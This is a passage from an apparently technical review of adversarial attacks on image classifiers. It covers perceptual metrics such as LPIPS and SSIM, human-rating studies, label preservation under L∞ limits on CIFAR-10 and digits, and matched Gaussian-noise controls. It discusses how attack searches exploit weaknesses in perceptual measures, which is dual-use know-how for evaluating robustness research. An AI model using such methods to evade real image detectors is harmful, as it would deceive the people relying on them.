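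The map of limits is hard to choose. A window that straddles the edge between a roof and the sky has a high standard deviation, so the simple rule above would allow large changes to the smooth sky beside the roof, where they would be easy to see. Better rules separate edges from texture, but each rule is another model of human vision that needs testing.

### Attacking the measure

Errors in LPIPS or SSIM may average out when a researcher compares finished images, but an attacker who searches within a limit will tend to find the errors that help the attack. In the LPIPS step, multiplying by (JᵀJ)⁻¹ enlarges the step in directions that barely affect φ, so the attack makes its biggest changes where the measure is least sensitive. If people are more sensitive there than the measure is, they can see the change even though the measured distance is small. The higher detection rate for the Lagrangian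 perceptual attack fits this explanation, although the study didn't test it.

Pixel norms are also imperfect measures of visibility, but an L∞ limit caps the change to every pixel value, which an LPIPS limit does not do.

Perceptual limits are also harder to compare when the network that measures distance is the one under attack, which Laidlaw and colleagues call a self-bounded attack. Each classifier then allows a different set of images, and the set changes during training as the network learns. Two defences tested this way at a limit of 0.25 haven't been tested against the same attack, so Laidlaw and colleagues used AlexNet to measure distance in their main comparisons. They found that AlexNet typically gives distances about twice as large as those from their ResNet-50 classifier, so they used a limit of 0.5 with AlexNet and 0.25 with the classifier itself.

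An attacker can also make LPIPS large with a small pixel change. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) attacks detectors that pass an image through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. These detectors label an image AI-generated if the rebuilt version is very close to the original. One of the attacks changes the input image to maximise the LPIPS distance between it and its rebuilt version.

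At an L∞ limit of only 3/255, that attack also produced a large average LPIPS distance from the original, about 0.38. An attack that targeted the autoencoder's compressed form of the image averaged 0.24 at the same limit. SSIM stayed near 0.96 for both. Demchenko and colleagues describe the attack with the higher LPIPS as "more apparent", but they didn't test this with human viewers, and LPIPS is a questionable measure of visibility for an attack designed to increase an LPIPS distance.

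### SCOOTER: scores against human ratings

In SCOOTER, Fazlija and colleagues provide the largest set of ratings for comparing scores with people's judgements of individual adversarial images. They studied six attacks with no pixel-norm limit. Three of these change colours. SemanticAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture, while cAdv and Natural Color Fool recolour parts of it. The other three, DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA, use diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators.

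The study had 346 participants after checks for colour vision, comprehension and attention. Each rated 50 real photographs and 50 images altered by one of the attacks, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). They saw images one at a time, without the originals.

Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test to check whether altered images look as real as unaltered ones. The test starts from the assumption that the average ratings of the two sets differ by more than 0.2 points, and an attack passes only if the data rule out a larger gap in both directions. The researchers based this margin on how much the average rating of real images varied across simulated groups of 50 participants.

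No attack came close to passing. Even for AdvPP, the most convincing attack, real images scored 0.59 and altered images scored −0.52, a gap of 1.1 points. This may be partly because the attacks had to fool a classifier trained to resist L∞ changes of 4/255, which probably required larger changes than fooling an ordinary classifier would.

Fazlija and colleagues then computed rank correlations between the ratings of individual altered images and 15 scores that measure distance from the original, including PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. A correlation of 0 means no relation. The table shows the score that correlated best with the ratings for each attack. TOPIQ and PieAPP, also among the 15, are computed by neural networks. The last column gives the average number of ratings per image.

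| Attack | Average rating, altered images | Best score | Correlation | Ratings per altered image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | −1.06 | TOPIQ | 0.46 | 8.8 |
| cAdv | −1.67 | PieAPP | 0.17 | 3.4 |
| Natural Color Fool | −1.69 | PSNR | 0.15 | 1.7 |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | TOPIQ | 0.27 | 2.2 |
| AdvPP | −0.52 | TOPIQ | 0.10 | 10.4 |
| ACA | −1.16 | TOPIQ | 0.14 | 2.3 |

The highest correlation exceeded 0.3 for only one attack, and LPIPS never had the highest. For Natural Color Fool, PSNR did best of the 15 measures, though it is only a rescaled pixel norm. SSIM ranked last for SemanticAdv, with a correlation of 0.07. TOPIQ was the most consistent measure overall, but its correlation for cAdv was slightly negative.

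These numbers probably understate how well the scores work on Natural Color Fool. Its images had fewer than two ratings each, on average, and nearly all the ratings were close to the bottom of the scale, so there was little reliable variation to predict. This doesn't explain the low results on AdvPP, where images had over ten ratings each and the ratings covered a wider range, yet no score got above 0.10.

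The more serious mismatch is that the scores measure how far an image is from its original, while the participants judged whether an image looked modified without seeing the original. SCOOTER is therefore strong evidence that these scores don't show whether an image looks suspicious on its own. It is weaker evidence about whether they show how visible a change is in a side-by-side comparison, where Fezza and colleagues found much higher correlations for attack noise of widely varying strength.

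Scores for whole collections of images did worse still. Fréchet distance compares the overall statistics of two collections, and a lower value is meant to indicate more realistic images. It ranked Natural Color Fool best, at 147, and AdvPP worst, at 1,865, but participants ranked them in the opposite order. Collection size may explain much of this, because Fréchet distance tends to be higher for small collections, and AdvPP produced only 241 successful images, compared with about 2,700 for Natural Color Fool.

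Fazlija and colleagues also tried replacing participants with GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, which cut the price per attack from £215 to about $5. GPT-4o gave negative ratings to at least 88% of the altered images for four of the attacks, but to only 29% for AdvPP. It may therefore be useful for rejecting obvious failures, but it can't confirm that an attack is good.

### Nine scores instead of one

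In *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that no single score is good enough and report nine. Six, including PSNR, LPIPS and multi-scale SSIM, compare the altered image with the original. Two, including NIQE, rate how natural the altered image looks by itself. The ninth, FID, is a Fréchet distance between the collections of altered and original images.

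Their results show that the choice can make a large difference. The table covers four of the attacks they tested, all at 16/255. Lower is better for all three scores.

| Attack | Success rate | LPIPS | NIQE | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 32% | 0.155 | 8.3 | 41 |
| MI-FGSM | 43% | 0.289 | 13.1 | 60 |
| MDCSMEF | 81% | 0.214 | 7.1 | 112 |
| OPS | 96% | 0.293 | 6.8 | 143 |

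Projected gradient descent makes the cleanest images of the four methods by LPIPS and FID. OPS scores best on NIQE, although its LPIPS is nearly twice that of projected gradient descent. A paper that reported only one of these scores could therefore support either conclusion, depending on which score it used.

Dai and colleagues also object to comparing attacks at a single ε. A strong attack can change an image much less than a weak one and still fool as many classifiers, so they vary ε from 2/255 to 32/255 and compare image quality at equal success rates. In a separate test at about 63% success, a modified version of OPS had an LPIPS of 0.042, while three attacks designed to be hard to see had 0.156, 0.162 and 0.320. The worst score, 0.320, belonged to PS Attack, even though it uses a model of human vision, a map of just-noticeable differences.

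The modification adds a penalty on the largest entry of δ. The largest entry usually stays at ε, but Dai and colleagues think fewer values reach ε, which leaves less visible speckle. With MI-FGSM at 16/255, the penalty reduced LPIPS from 0.289 to 0.198 and improved the other eight scores, while the success rate rose slightly. The L∞ size did not change.

All nine scores agree here, so the modified attack very probably distorts images less. The agreement is weaker evidence than nine separate measurements would be, because several of the scores rely on similar network features and may share the same errors. The scores also don't measure the point at which distortion becomes visible. Dai and colleagues accept that none of the nine fully matches human perception and say the next step is to test with people.

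### Comparisons with JPEG, cropping and blur

An LPIPS value of 0.07 is hard for most readers to interpret, so some papers compare the attack with everyday changes to an image. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* uses JPEG compression at quality 95, which is nearly lossless, and a two-pixel crop followed by resizing. The table lists that paper's averages beside those from *RAID* and from Demchenko and colleagues.

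| Change | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| *Vision-Language Model Confidence*: JPEG, quality 95 | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| *Vision-Language Model Confidence*: attack, 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| *Vision-Language Model Confidence*: two-pixel crop | 0.074 | 0.696 |
| *RAID*: attack, 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| *RAID*: attack, 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| *RAID*: attack, 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Demchenko and colleagues: attack on the compressed form, 3/255 | about 0.24 | about 0.96 |
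| Demchenko and colleagues: attack on LPIPS, 3/255 | about 0.38 | about 0.96 |

The studies used different images and image sizes, and possibly different versions of LPIPS, so small differences between their scores don't matter, but large ones are harder to dismiss. *RAID*'s attack at 16/255 and one of Demchenko and colleagues' attacks at 3/255 both have an LPIPS of 0.24, but SSIM is 0.63 for *RAID*'s attack and 0.96 for the other. On average, an LPIPS limit of 0.25 would admit both attacks, while an SSIM limit of 0.9 would exclude *RAID*'s.

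LPIPS values also vary widely around their averages. At 8/255, *RAID*'s values have a mean of 0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.07. *Vision-Language Model Confidence* reports one altered image at 0.385, more than five times the average, and acknowledges that a minority of the changes are perceptible on close inspection.

How large an attack is relative to ordinary image changes, such as cropping or compression, depends on the score. By LPIPS, the attack in *Vision-Language Model Confidence* is about 10% smaller than a two-pixel crop. By SSIM, measured as the distance from a perfect score of 1, it is about a third as large as the crop. The attack is eleven times as large as light JPEG compression by LPIPS and about three times as large by SSIM.

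The result also depends on the type and strength of the ordinary change the researcher picks. Demchenko and colleagues compared their attacks with JPEG compression, blur and noise at a range of strengths. JPEG images got lower LPIPS values than the attacks even when compression had left significant artefacts. An attack that matched one of those images on LPIPS would therefore score only as well as a visibly damaged picture.

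The crop is a poor reference point for the opposite reason. Like the one-pixel shift, it scores badly even though nothing in the picture looks wrong. An attack with the same LPIPS leaves the scene in place but covers it with a pattern, which may be easier to notice than the crop.

Resemblance to an ordinary distortion does support a narrower claim about the classifier. If a system copes with JPEG compression or blur but fails under an attack with the same score, the size of the change, as measured by that score, can't explain the failure. Demchenko and colleagues' attacks, for example, generally harmed the detectors more than JPEG, blur or noise did at the same LPIPS. To support a claim about people, a researcher would have to show viewers the attacked, compressed and cropped images and compare how often they notice each change. Laidlaw and colleagues' one-second test would be enough for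 a start, but none of the three papers in the table reports a similar test.

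## Does an image inside the limit keep its true label?

Most images attacked within the standard limits keep their true label. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, however, roughly 5% to 10% of images no longer look like their labeled class when the attack targets a strongly defended network. Attacks on ordinary networks seem to change an image's true class much less often.

### Visible changes and changed labels

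A change can be visible without altering what the picture shows. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) chose a limit of 32/255 so that people would notice the noise on a screen. People with unlimited time to look still generally saw the original cat or spider.

Changing a few pixels can change an image's true label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. A viewer with both versions can see the difference, but someone with only the altered digit sees a 5 and may have no reason to suspect it was changed.

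A change is label-preserving if people still give the image its original label. Human judgement is almost the only test available, because an altered photograph no longer records a real scene. The result therefore depends on who labels the image, how long they look, which labels they can choose from and how many of them must agree.

### The CIFAR-10 estimate

Bartoldson and colleagues tested the 8/255 limit on a network that they had adversarially trained on 500 million samples, most of them synthetic. It correctly labelled 93.68% of the 10,000 test images when they were clean and 73.71% under AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that RobustBench uses. Under attack, it mislabelled the other 2,629 images.

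Three members of the research team labelled those 2,629 attacked images. They worked in batches of 100 on a web page, chose one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes for each image, and marked their confidence as low or higher. They also labelled the clean versions. GPT-4 labelled the attacked images too, and got 44% right.

The "about 10%" estimate comes from the three people's average accuracy. If they would have labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, an error rate of about 9.5%. This implies that they labelled about 64% of the 2,629 correctly. The paper reports that this is 25% below their accuracy on the clean versions, so they must also have mislabelled about 11% of the clean versions if the 25% is in percentage points, or about 15% if it is relative. Three or four of the 9.5 points would therefore be errors they would have made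 without any attack.

A direct count gives a lower figure. Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of these, most participants made the same wrong choice as the network, often because the attack had added a recognisable bird, deer or dog. The rest no longer showed anything clearly.

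Robust accuracy has barely improved since the 2024 record. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a later network as the most robust, at 75.28%. It is Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 network with a step added from *MeanSparse* (Amini and colleagues, 2024), which blocks small variations of each internal feature around its average. This step also hampers attacks that follow gradients. When attackers replace it with a smooth approximation while computing the gradient, accuracy falls to 73.10%. RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy under the strongest known attack, and in April 2026 it still listed the original network first, at 73.71%.

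### How firm is the 90% ceiling?

Bartoldson and colleagues also predicted a ceiling without using human labels. They trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million synthetic images and fitted a curve to the loss, a measure of error. For synthetic images as good as real ones, one version of the curve is

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of adjustable values in the network, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. As N and D grow without limit, the first two terms vanish and leave E, which came out at 0.48. A straight line fitted to the results of real networks converts loss to accuracy:

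accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss

A loss of 0.48 gives 89.8%. Even reaching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024.

The close match between this ceiling and the human study is weaker support than it looks. The line extrapolates from networks that never got past about 75%, and a second version of the curve gives an E of 0.52, which the same line converts to 86.8%. The human figure could also easily shift by a few points. It would fall to 89% if people mislabelled 2% of the 7,371 attacked images they were not shown.

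The study used 2,629 images, so sampling error should be small. Its weaknesses are that only three people labelled the images, all of them team members familiar with CIFAR-10, and that another team might have chosen a different rule for validity. Every labeller's accuracy dropped by at least 21%, which is good evidence that 8/255 attacks make some images no longer fit their labels. The 90% figure is less certain, and the true value could plausibly be 86% or 94%.

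Human accuracy isn't a strict upper limit for a network either, because the benchmark counts the original label as correct. A network can outscore people by keeping that label on perturbed images that people label differently. Some of the digit classifiers that Tramèr and colleagues tested do this.

### Why attacks on robust networks affect people more

A simple classifier shows the likely reason. Suppose it has to separate two classes, and that colour value i averages +μᵢ in one class and −μᵢ in the other, with every μᵢ positive. If the classifier gives each value a positive weight wᵢ and adds up the results, its average margin in favour of the right class is Σwᵢμᵢ. An attacker with an L∞ limit of ε can reduce this by Σwᵢε, which leaves

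Σwᵢ(μᵢ − ε)

Without an attacker, every value with a nonzero μᵢ helps the classifier, so it comes to rely on thousands of faint cues. An attacker can fool it by flipping these cues, which mean nothing to people. Adversarial training discards them because, under attack, a value only helps if μᵢ is larger than ε. To fool the resulting robust classifier, the attacker has to alter strong cues that people also use, such as edges and textures.

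Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found the same pattern with real networks. They attacked an ordinary network and three adversarially trained ones, starting from the same photographs. They showed the images to 119 online participants for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. At an L2 limit of 30, attacks on the ordinary network changed almost none of the participants' answers, while attacks on a network trained at an L2 limit of 3 changed about 90%. When the researchers targeted a particular animal, participants named it 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected by chance.

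Viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, so haste alone doesn't explain the mistakes. But the L2 limit of 30 was generous. On a 224×224 colour image it averages about 20 levels per value, while changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 size of only 12.2. Gaziv and colleagues chose the limit because random changes of that size don't affect people's labels. The result is therefore strong evidence that the pattern of a change matters, but weak evidence about changes within 8/255.

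### Smaller effects from other attacks

Elsayed and colleagues had reported an effect on people five years earlier, using brief glimpses and a larger perturbation limit than usual. They designed the noise to fool ten networks at once, some fitted with a layer that imitates the blur of the human eye. 38 people saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of high-contrast patterns. They then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. As a control, the researchers turned the same noise upside down before adding it, which keeps its size and statistics but breaks its match with the photograph.

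According to the supplement to *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, 22 of 35 people did worse on attacked images of pets than on the flipped control, as did 16 of 24 people shown spiders and snakes and 23 of 32 shown vegetables. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with the same limit and group sizes, evidently the same data, and reports that the error rate rose by 4 to 9 percentage points.

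Some of that rise may occur simply because large noise hides parts of the picture that matter, as Veerabadran and colleagues accept. In a version with cats and dogs and no time limit, 50 people made 13.5% errors on attacked images and 8.9% on the control. A separate test by Elsayed and colleagues is harder to explain by hidden detail. They showed people, for example, an aeroplane altered towards "dog" at 40/255 and made them answer "cat" or "dog". People chose the attacker's class more often than chance in all three groups.

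Veerabadran and colleagues then tested limits from 2/255 to 16/255 with no time limit. In one experiment, 389 people saw two altered versions of the same picture, for example one pushed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They picked the more cat-like version in some blocks and the more truck-like one in others. At 2/255 they agreed with the attack 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that hadn't been used to create the altered images agreed 85.3% of the time.

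This effect is real, but it doesn't change an image's true label. An omelette can seem slightly more cat-like than another and still be an omelette. When people were shown single images and asked what they were, they made few errors even at 16/255.

| Study | Networks attacked | Limit | Viewing | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | Ten ordinary ones together | 32/255 | 63–71 ms | 4 to 9 points more errors than the control |
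| Veerabadran and colleagues | Several together | 2/255 | Pairs, no time limit | 52% choose as predicted, 50% by chance |
| Gaziv and colleagues | Ordinary | L2 of 30 | 200 ms | Almost none |
| Gaziv and colleagues | Adversarially trained | L2 of 30 | 200 ms | About 90% of answers change |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | Adversarially trained | 8/255 | No set time limit | 7.3% of test images invalid |

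Forced choices can exaggerate agreement between people and networks. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement fell to near chance when they controlled for the choice of images and answer options. Much of the earlier agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on features such as colour. Veerabadran and colleagues asked two opposite questions about the same pair of images, which rules out a general preference for the cleaner-looking image, but guesses based on colour could still produce their 52% result. Such guesses are very unlikely to explain the 60% that Gaziv and colleagues found with nine options.

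### When the label changes and the classifier's answer doesn't

An ordinary adversarial example changes the classifier's answer while the true label stays the same. Tramèr and colleagues studied the opposite error, which they call an invariance-based adversarial example: the change alters the true label, but the classifier keeps its old answer. For an image x with label y, the smallest change that makes people choose another label is

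ε*(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that people give x + δ a label other than y

not counting images that people can't label at all. If the limit ε is larger than ε*(x), the rules of the benchmark contradict the task. Some allowed image now belongs to another class, and a classifier that recognises this fails the test, while one that sticks to y passes and is wrong.

A program made such images from handwritten digits by searching the training set for the closest digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and using that digit to build the change. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. The table shows the share of altered digits for which at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new label.

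| L∞ limit | Made by the program | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

These results weaken the ink argument for large limits on digits. A limit of 0.3 or 0.4 is too small to turn a blank pixel into ink, but adding faint strokes while dimming the original ones can evidently change people's answer.

One of the classifiers had a mathematical proof that it would keep the right answer on 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 digits at that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. It agreed with people on 12% of the handmade digits. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label, and many of these digits changed enough that their original label is no longer true.

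Robust training made networks more likely to miss a change in the true label. Among digits that people relabelled after changes of up to 0.3, an undefended network agreed with the new label on 33%, and the network that Mądry and colleagues trained at 0.3 agreed on none. This comparison covers only a few dozen digits. Too wide a limit therefore makes the score unreliable and also trains the network to ignore differences that matter.

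Photographs have the same problem in principle. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using an L2 change of 19, while random noise of the same size was imperceptible. They also point to CIFAR-10 defences that aim for robustness to changes of 32/255, although changes of that size can turn an image of one class into an image of another. A network that was fully robust at that limit would have to give some dogs and frogs the same label.

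### Possible repairs

The simplest repair is to lower the limit, which reduces the number of images for which ε exceeds ε*(x). It is unclear how much lower the limit should be for CIFAR-10, because Bartoldson and colleagues collected human labels only at 8/255. A lower limit also excludes harmless changes that alter pixel values more, such as shifting the image slightly. Nor does it fully prevent the opposite error, since even digit networks trained at limits below 0.1 did worse than an undefended network on the relabelled digits. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data helped, but those networks still did worse than the undefended one when the training limit was large.

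In theory, it would be better to set a separate limit for each image, just below ε*(x), the size of the smallest change that alters the image's true label. But ε*(x) is hard to find. If someone alters the true label with a change of a given size, ε*(x) can be no larger than that size. Failing to find a smaller change that works, even after many attempts, doesn't prove that none exists.

Tramèr and colleagues show that a formula is unlikely to solve this problem. If a distance always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, giving a new image the label of its nearest labelled example would always classify it correctly. Finding such a distance is therefore as hard as classifying the images. Setting a separate limit for each image can still be an improvement, but those limits will be approximate.

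The remaining option is to ask people whether an image still matches its label. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the benchmark, which raises their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% (7,371 of the remaining 9,273). Removal can only raise this score, because they looked for invalid images only among the network's failures. Their list also applies only to that network, because an attack on another network produces different images. Attacks on more robust networks may produce more convincing images.

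Relabelling the images would be fairer than removing them, because the network would get credit where people made the same "mistake". Counting those 284 or so images as correct would raise its score to about 76.6%. But people would also have to check the 7,371 images it apparently got right, because any whose true label had changed would be wrongly counted as correct. Labelling a random sample of 500 attacked images, including apparent successes, would estimate the share of changed labels to within about 2.5 percentage points if that share is near 9%.

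## What does Gaussian noise of the same size show about an attack?

Gaussian noise of the same size shows whether an attack works because of its pattern or just its size. A large enough change of any kind will make a classifier fail, so errors under attack alone don't show that the attacker's search made the attack more effective. Noise can also be used as a poison, but as a control it has to match the attack's size without sharing its pattern.

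Gaussian noise of the same size shows how much of an attack's effect comes from the size of the perturbation and how much from its pattern. Suppose a classifier mislabels 5% of clean images, 8% of noisy ones and 60% of attacked ones. The attack adds 55 percentage points of error, of which size accounts for about 3 and the pattern for the rest. If the noise caused as many errors as the attack, the attacker would have gained nothing by searching for a pattern.

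### The first controls

Szegedy and colleagues used noise as a control in 2013. In one test they added Gaussian noise with a σ of 1 to handwritten digits on the 0-to-1 scale, so a typical change was as large as the difference between blank paper and full ink. The noisy digits are hardly readable, but 51% still got the right label. Attacks with a root-mean-square change of only about 0.06 reduced the targeted networks' accuracy to 0%. The noise and the attacks weren't matched in size, but this strengthens the conclusion, because the noise was about 16 times as large and did less harm.

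They also ran a matched test on three small networks. Networks A and B were trained on the same 30,000 digits, and network C on a different 30,000. The table gives error rates on test digits. Sizes are root-mean-square changes.

| Change | Size | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Attack on network A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
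| Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| Attack on network A, enlarged | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |

The control is most useful for network C, because an error rate of 5.9% is low enough that slight degradation of the digits could have explained it. Noise of almost the same size produced an error rate of only 2.4%, so most of the increase must come from a pattern that the attacker had designed for another network.

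A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether training on random noise protects a network as well as adversarial training does. Adversarial training had cut a network's error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. As controls, they trained one network on digits with either +ε or −ε added at random to each pixel, and another on digits with a uniform random number between −ε and ε added to each pixel. These networks had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% on attacked digits, so random changes gave almost no protection.

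The random signs closely match the fast gradient sign method, which also moves every pixel by exactly ε, so the two changes are equal in every norm before clipping to valid colours. Goodfellow and colleagues explain the failure by noting that random noise has an average effect of zero on any weighted sum of pixels. The noise often barely affects the network's answer, and sometimes it makes the digit easier to classify.

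### The gap for a linear classifier

If a classifier adds up n weighted colour values, an attacker with an L∞ limit of ε can shift the sum by up to ε times the total of the absolute weights, or ε‖w‖₁.

Gaussian noise shifts the sum by Σwᵢδᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight on value i and the δᵢ are independent with standard deviation σ. The average shift is zero. Variances of independent numbers add, so the variance of the shift is σ²Σwᵢ² and its standard deviation is

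σ√(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²) = σ‖w‖₂

Dividing the attack's shift by the typical shift from noise gives

(ε/σ) · ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂

If all the weights have the same magnitude and σ = ε, this ratio equals √n, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a 224×224 colour image. The n small contributions all push in the same direction under attack, whereas most of them cancel under noise.

In the earlier example of a 224×224 image and weights of 0.01, an attack at 8/255 shifted the sum by about 47. Noise with a σ of 8/255 typically shifts it by 0.12, and by more than 0.4 in only about one draw in a thousand. The same arithmetic works in reverse, so a classifier's errors under noise help indicate how close its nearest error is.

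The gap under an L∞ limit depends on the weights. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) shows that for weights in a random direction, the gap approaches 0.8√n, or 44 and 310 for the two image sizes. If only one weight is nonzero, the gap disappears, because the attacker can change the pixel value it multiplies by at most ε, and noise changes that value by about as much.

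An attacker with an L2 budget of r can shift the sum by r‖w‖₂. Gaussian noise of the same L2 size has σ = r/√n and typically shifts it by r‖w‖₂/√n, so the ratio of the two shifts is √n whatever the weights. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) distinguished robustness to attacks from robustness to random noise in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, an early theoretical paper on linear and quadratic classifiers.

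### Networks with curved boundaries

Neural networks aren't linear, but a similar result holds if the boundary between two labels is nearly flat close to the image. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, measure flatness by the largest ball that fits on one side of the boundary and touches it, with a larger ball meaning a flatter boundary. If the boundary is flat enough relative to its distance from the image, random noise needs an L2 size roughly √n times that of the smallest successful attack to change the label.

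They also analysed partly random changes, in which the attacker may combine only m randomly chosen directions in an image space of n dimensions. With this restriction, the smallest successful change is about √(n/m) times as large as without it. If m is 1% of n, the change is only about ten times as large, so letting the attacker search even a small share of the directions makes noise far more dangerous.

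The experiments tested LeNet on digits and CIFAR-10, and VGG-F and VGG-19 on ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. When m was between n/100 and n/4, the average result was always within 10% of the prediction.

Those tests all use many more random directions than a Gaussian control, which uses one. The theory is also weaker for a single direction, because the flatness condition gets stricter as m falls. Fawzi and colleagues report that estimates from plane sections of one network's boundary meet this condition at m = n/1,000, which would still be about 150 directions for a 224×224 colour image. Even for a two-class linear classifier, they guarantee only that the noise needed in one random direction is, with 90% probability, between about 0.3 and 33 times the √n estimate.

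For 200 ImageNet images, Franceschi and colleagues measured the size at which fully random noise changed VGG-19's classification in 1.5% of draws. For every norm they tried, this size closely matched a prediction based on the smallest attack they could find. The prediction has one fitted constant, 0.72, which they had fitted on a linear digit classifier and reused unchanged, so the match is good evidence that the linear argument carries over to at least this network.

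### What to match

A paper that compares an attack with "noise of the same size" has to state how it measures size, because different measures give noise of very different strengths.

To match an attack's L2 size, a program draws Gaussian noise and multiplies it by the target size divided by the noise's L2 norm. *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders* (2026) does this for attacks on radio signals, and the method works equally well for images. The target should be the size of the attack found for that image, which is often below the limit.

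Matching the variance gives almost the same result as matching the L2 size, because the L2 size of a Gaussian draw with fixed σ varies by only about 1.3% for a 32×32 image and 0.2% for a 224×224 one. But variance ignores the average change. An attack that brightened every value by 8 levels would have zero variance, so matching variance alone would produce no noise. *NoiseCAM* (Tan, Renkhoff and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by giving its noise the same mean and standard deviation as each attack.

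Matching the maximum is harder, because Gaussian noise has no fixed maximum. The largest of 3,072 Gaussian values is typically about 3.7σ from zero, and the largest of 150,528 is about 4.6σ. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 8/255 has the same L2 size as an attack that changes every value by 8/255, but its largest change is about 30 levels, well over the limit of 8. Keeping the noise within the limit without clipping would mean reducing σ to about 2.2 levels, leaving it with just over a quarter of the attack's L2 size.

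Clipping the noise to ±ε enforces the limit but also makes the noise smaller. The table compares several controls for a 32×32 colour image and an attack that changes every value by 8 levels. The figures do not include the effect of clipping to valid colours.

| Change | Root-mean-square change, levels | L2 size | Largest change, levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 8.0 | 1.74 | 8 |
| Gaussian, σ = 8, not clipped | 8.0 | 1.74 | about 30 |
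| Gaussian, σ = 8, clipped to ±8 | 5.7 | 1.25 | 8 |
| Gaussian, σ = 4, clipped to ±8 | 3.8 | 0.83 | 8 |
| Gaussian, σ = 2.2, not clipped | 2.2 | 0.47 | about 8 |
| Uniform between −8 and 8 | 4.6 | 1.00 | 8 |
| Random signs, +8 or −8 | 8.0 | 1.74 | 8 |

For an L∞ attack that uses its full budget, random signs are thus a better control than Gaussian noise of any σ. If the attack leaves many values below the limit, keeping each value's magnitude and randomizing its sign also matches every norm.

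Comparisons between attacks have the same problem. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) describes an attack that shifts its changes towards the parts of an image that matter most to the classifier. On CIFAR-10, as the setting that controls this shift rose from 0 to 0.35, the share of the total change in the most important tenth of locations rose from 11% to 28%, and the success rate rose from 10% to 21%. The attack's average change per value is no larger than that of competing attacks, but its largest change to any single value (the L∞ size) is consistently larger. Better placement probably explains much of the improvement, but the comparison can't rule out a contribution from the larger maximum change.

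A researcher can instead raise σ until the noisy and attacked images have the same LPIPS or SSIM score. If the score is a fair measure of distortion, this is the better way to test whether an attack does more harm than noise that distorts the image equally. Researchers should set σ separately for each image. In *RAID*, attacks at 16/255 have an average LPIPS of 0.24 with a standard deviation of 0.13, so noise tuned to the average would be far too strong for some images and too weak for others.

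### Noise lost at the ends of the colour scale

Clipping pixels to the valid colour range can make Gaussian noise smaller than the attack it was scaled to match. A black pixel can't get darker, so negative noise has no effect on it. In a digit image, where nearly all pixels are at one end of the scale, clipping removes about half the squared L2 size of modest Gaussian noise, which reduces its L2 size to about 71% of the intended value. Clipping also shifts the noise's average, since black areas can only get lighter.

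Simply enlarging the noise causes more clipping. Rauber and Bethge (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling*, give an exact solution. For an L2 target of r, they look for the multiplier η that satisfies

Σ min(η²δᵢ², cᵢ²) = r²

where cᵢ is the distance from pixel value i to the end of the scale in the direction of δᵢ. Plotted against η², the left side is a chain of straight segments that bends wherever another value reaches the end of the scale. The program sorts the bends, finds the segment on which the total reaches r², and reads off η. Earlier software had approximated η by trial and error.

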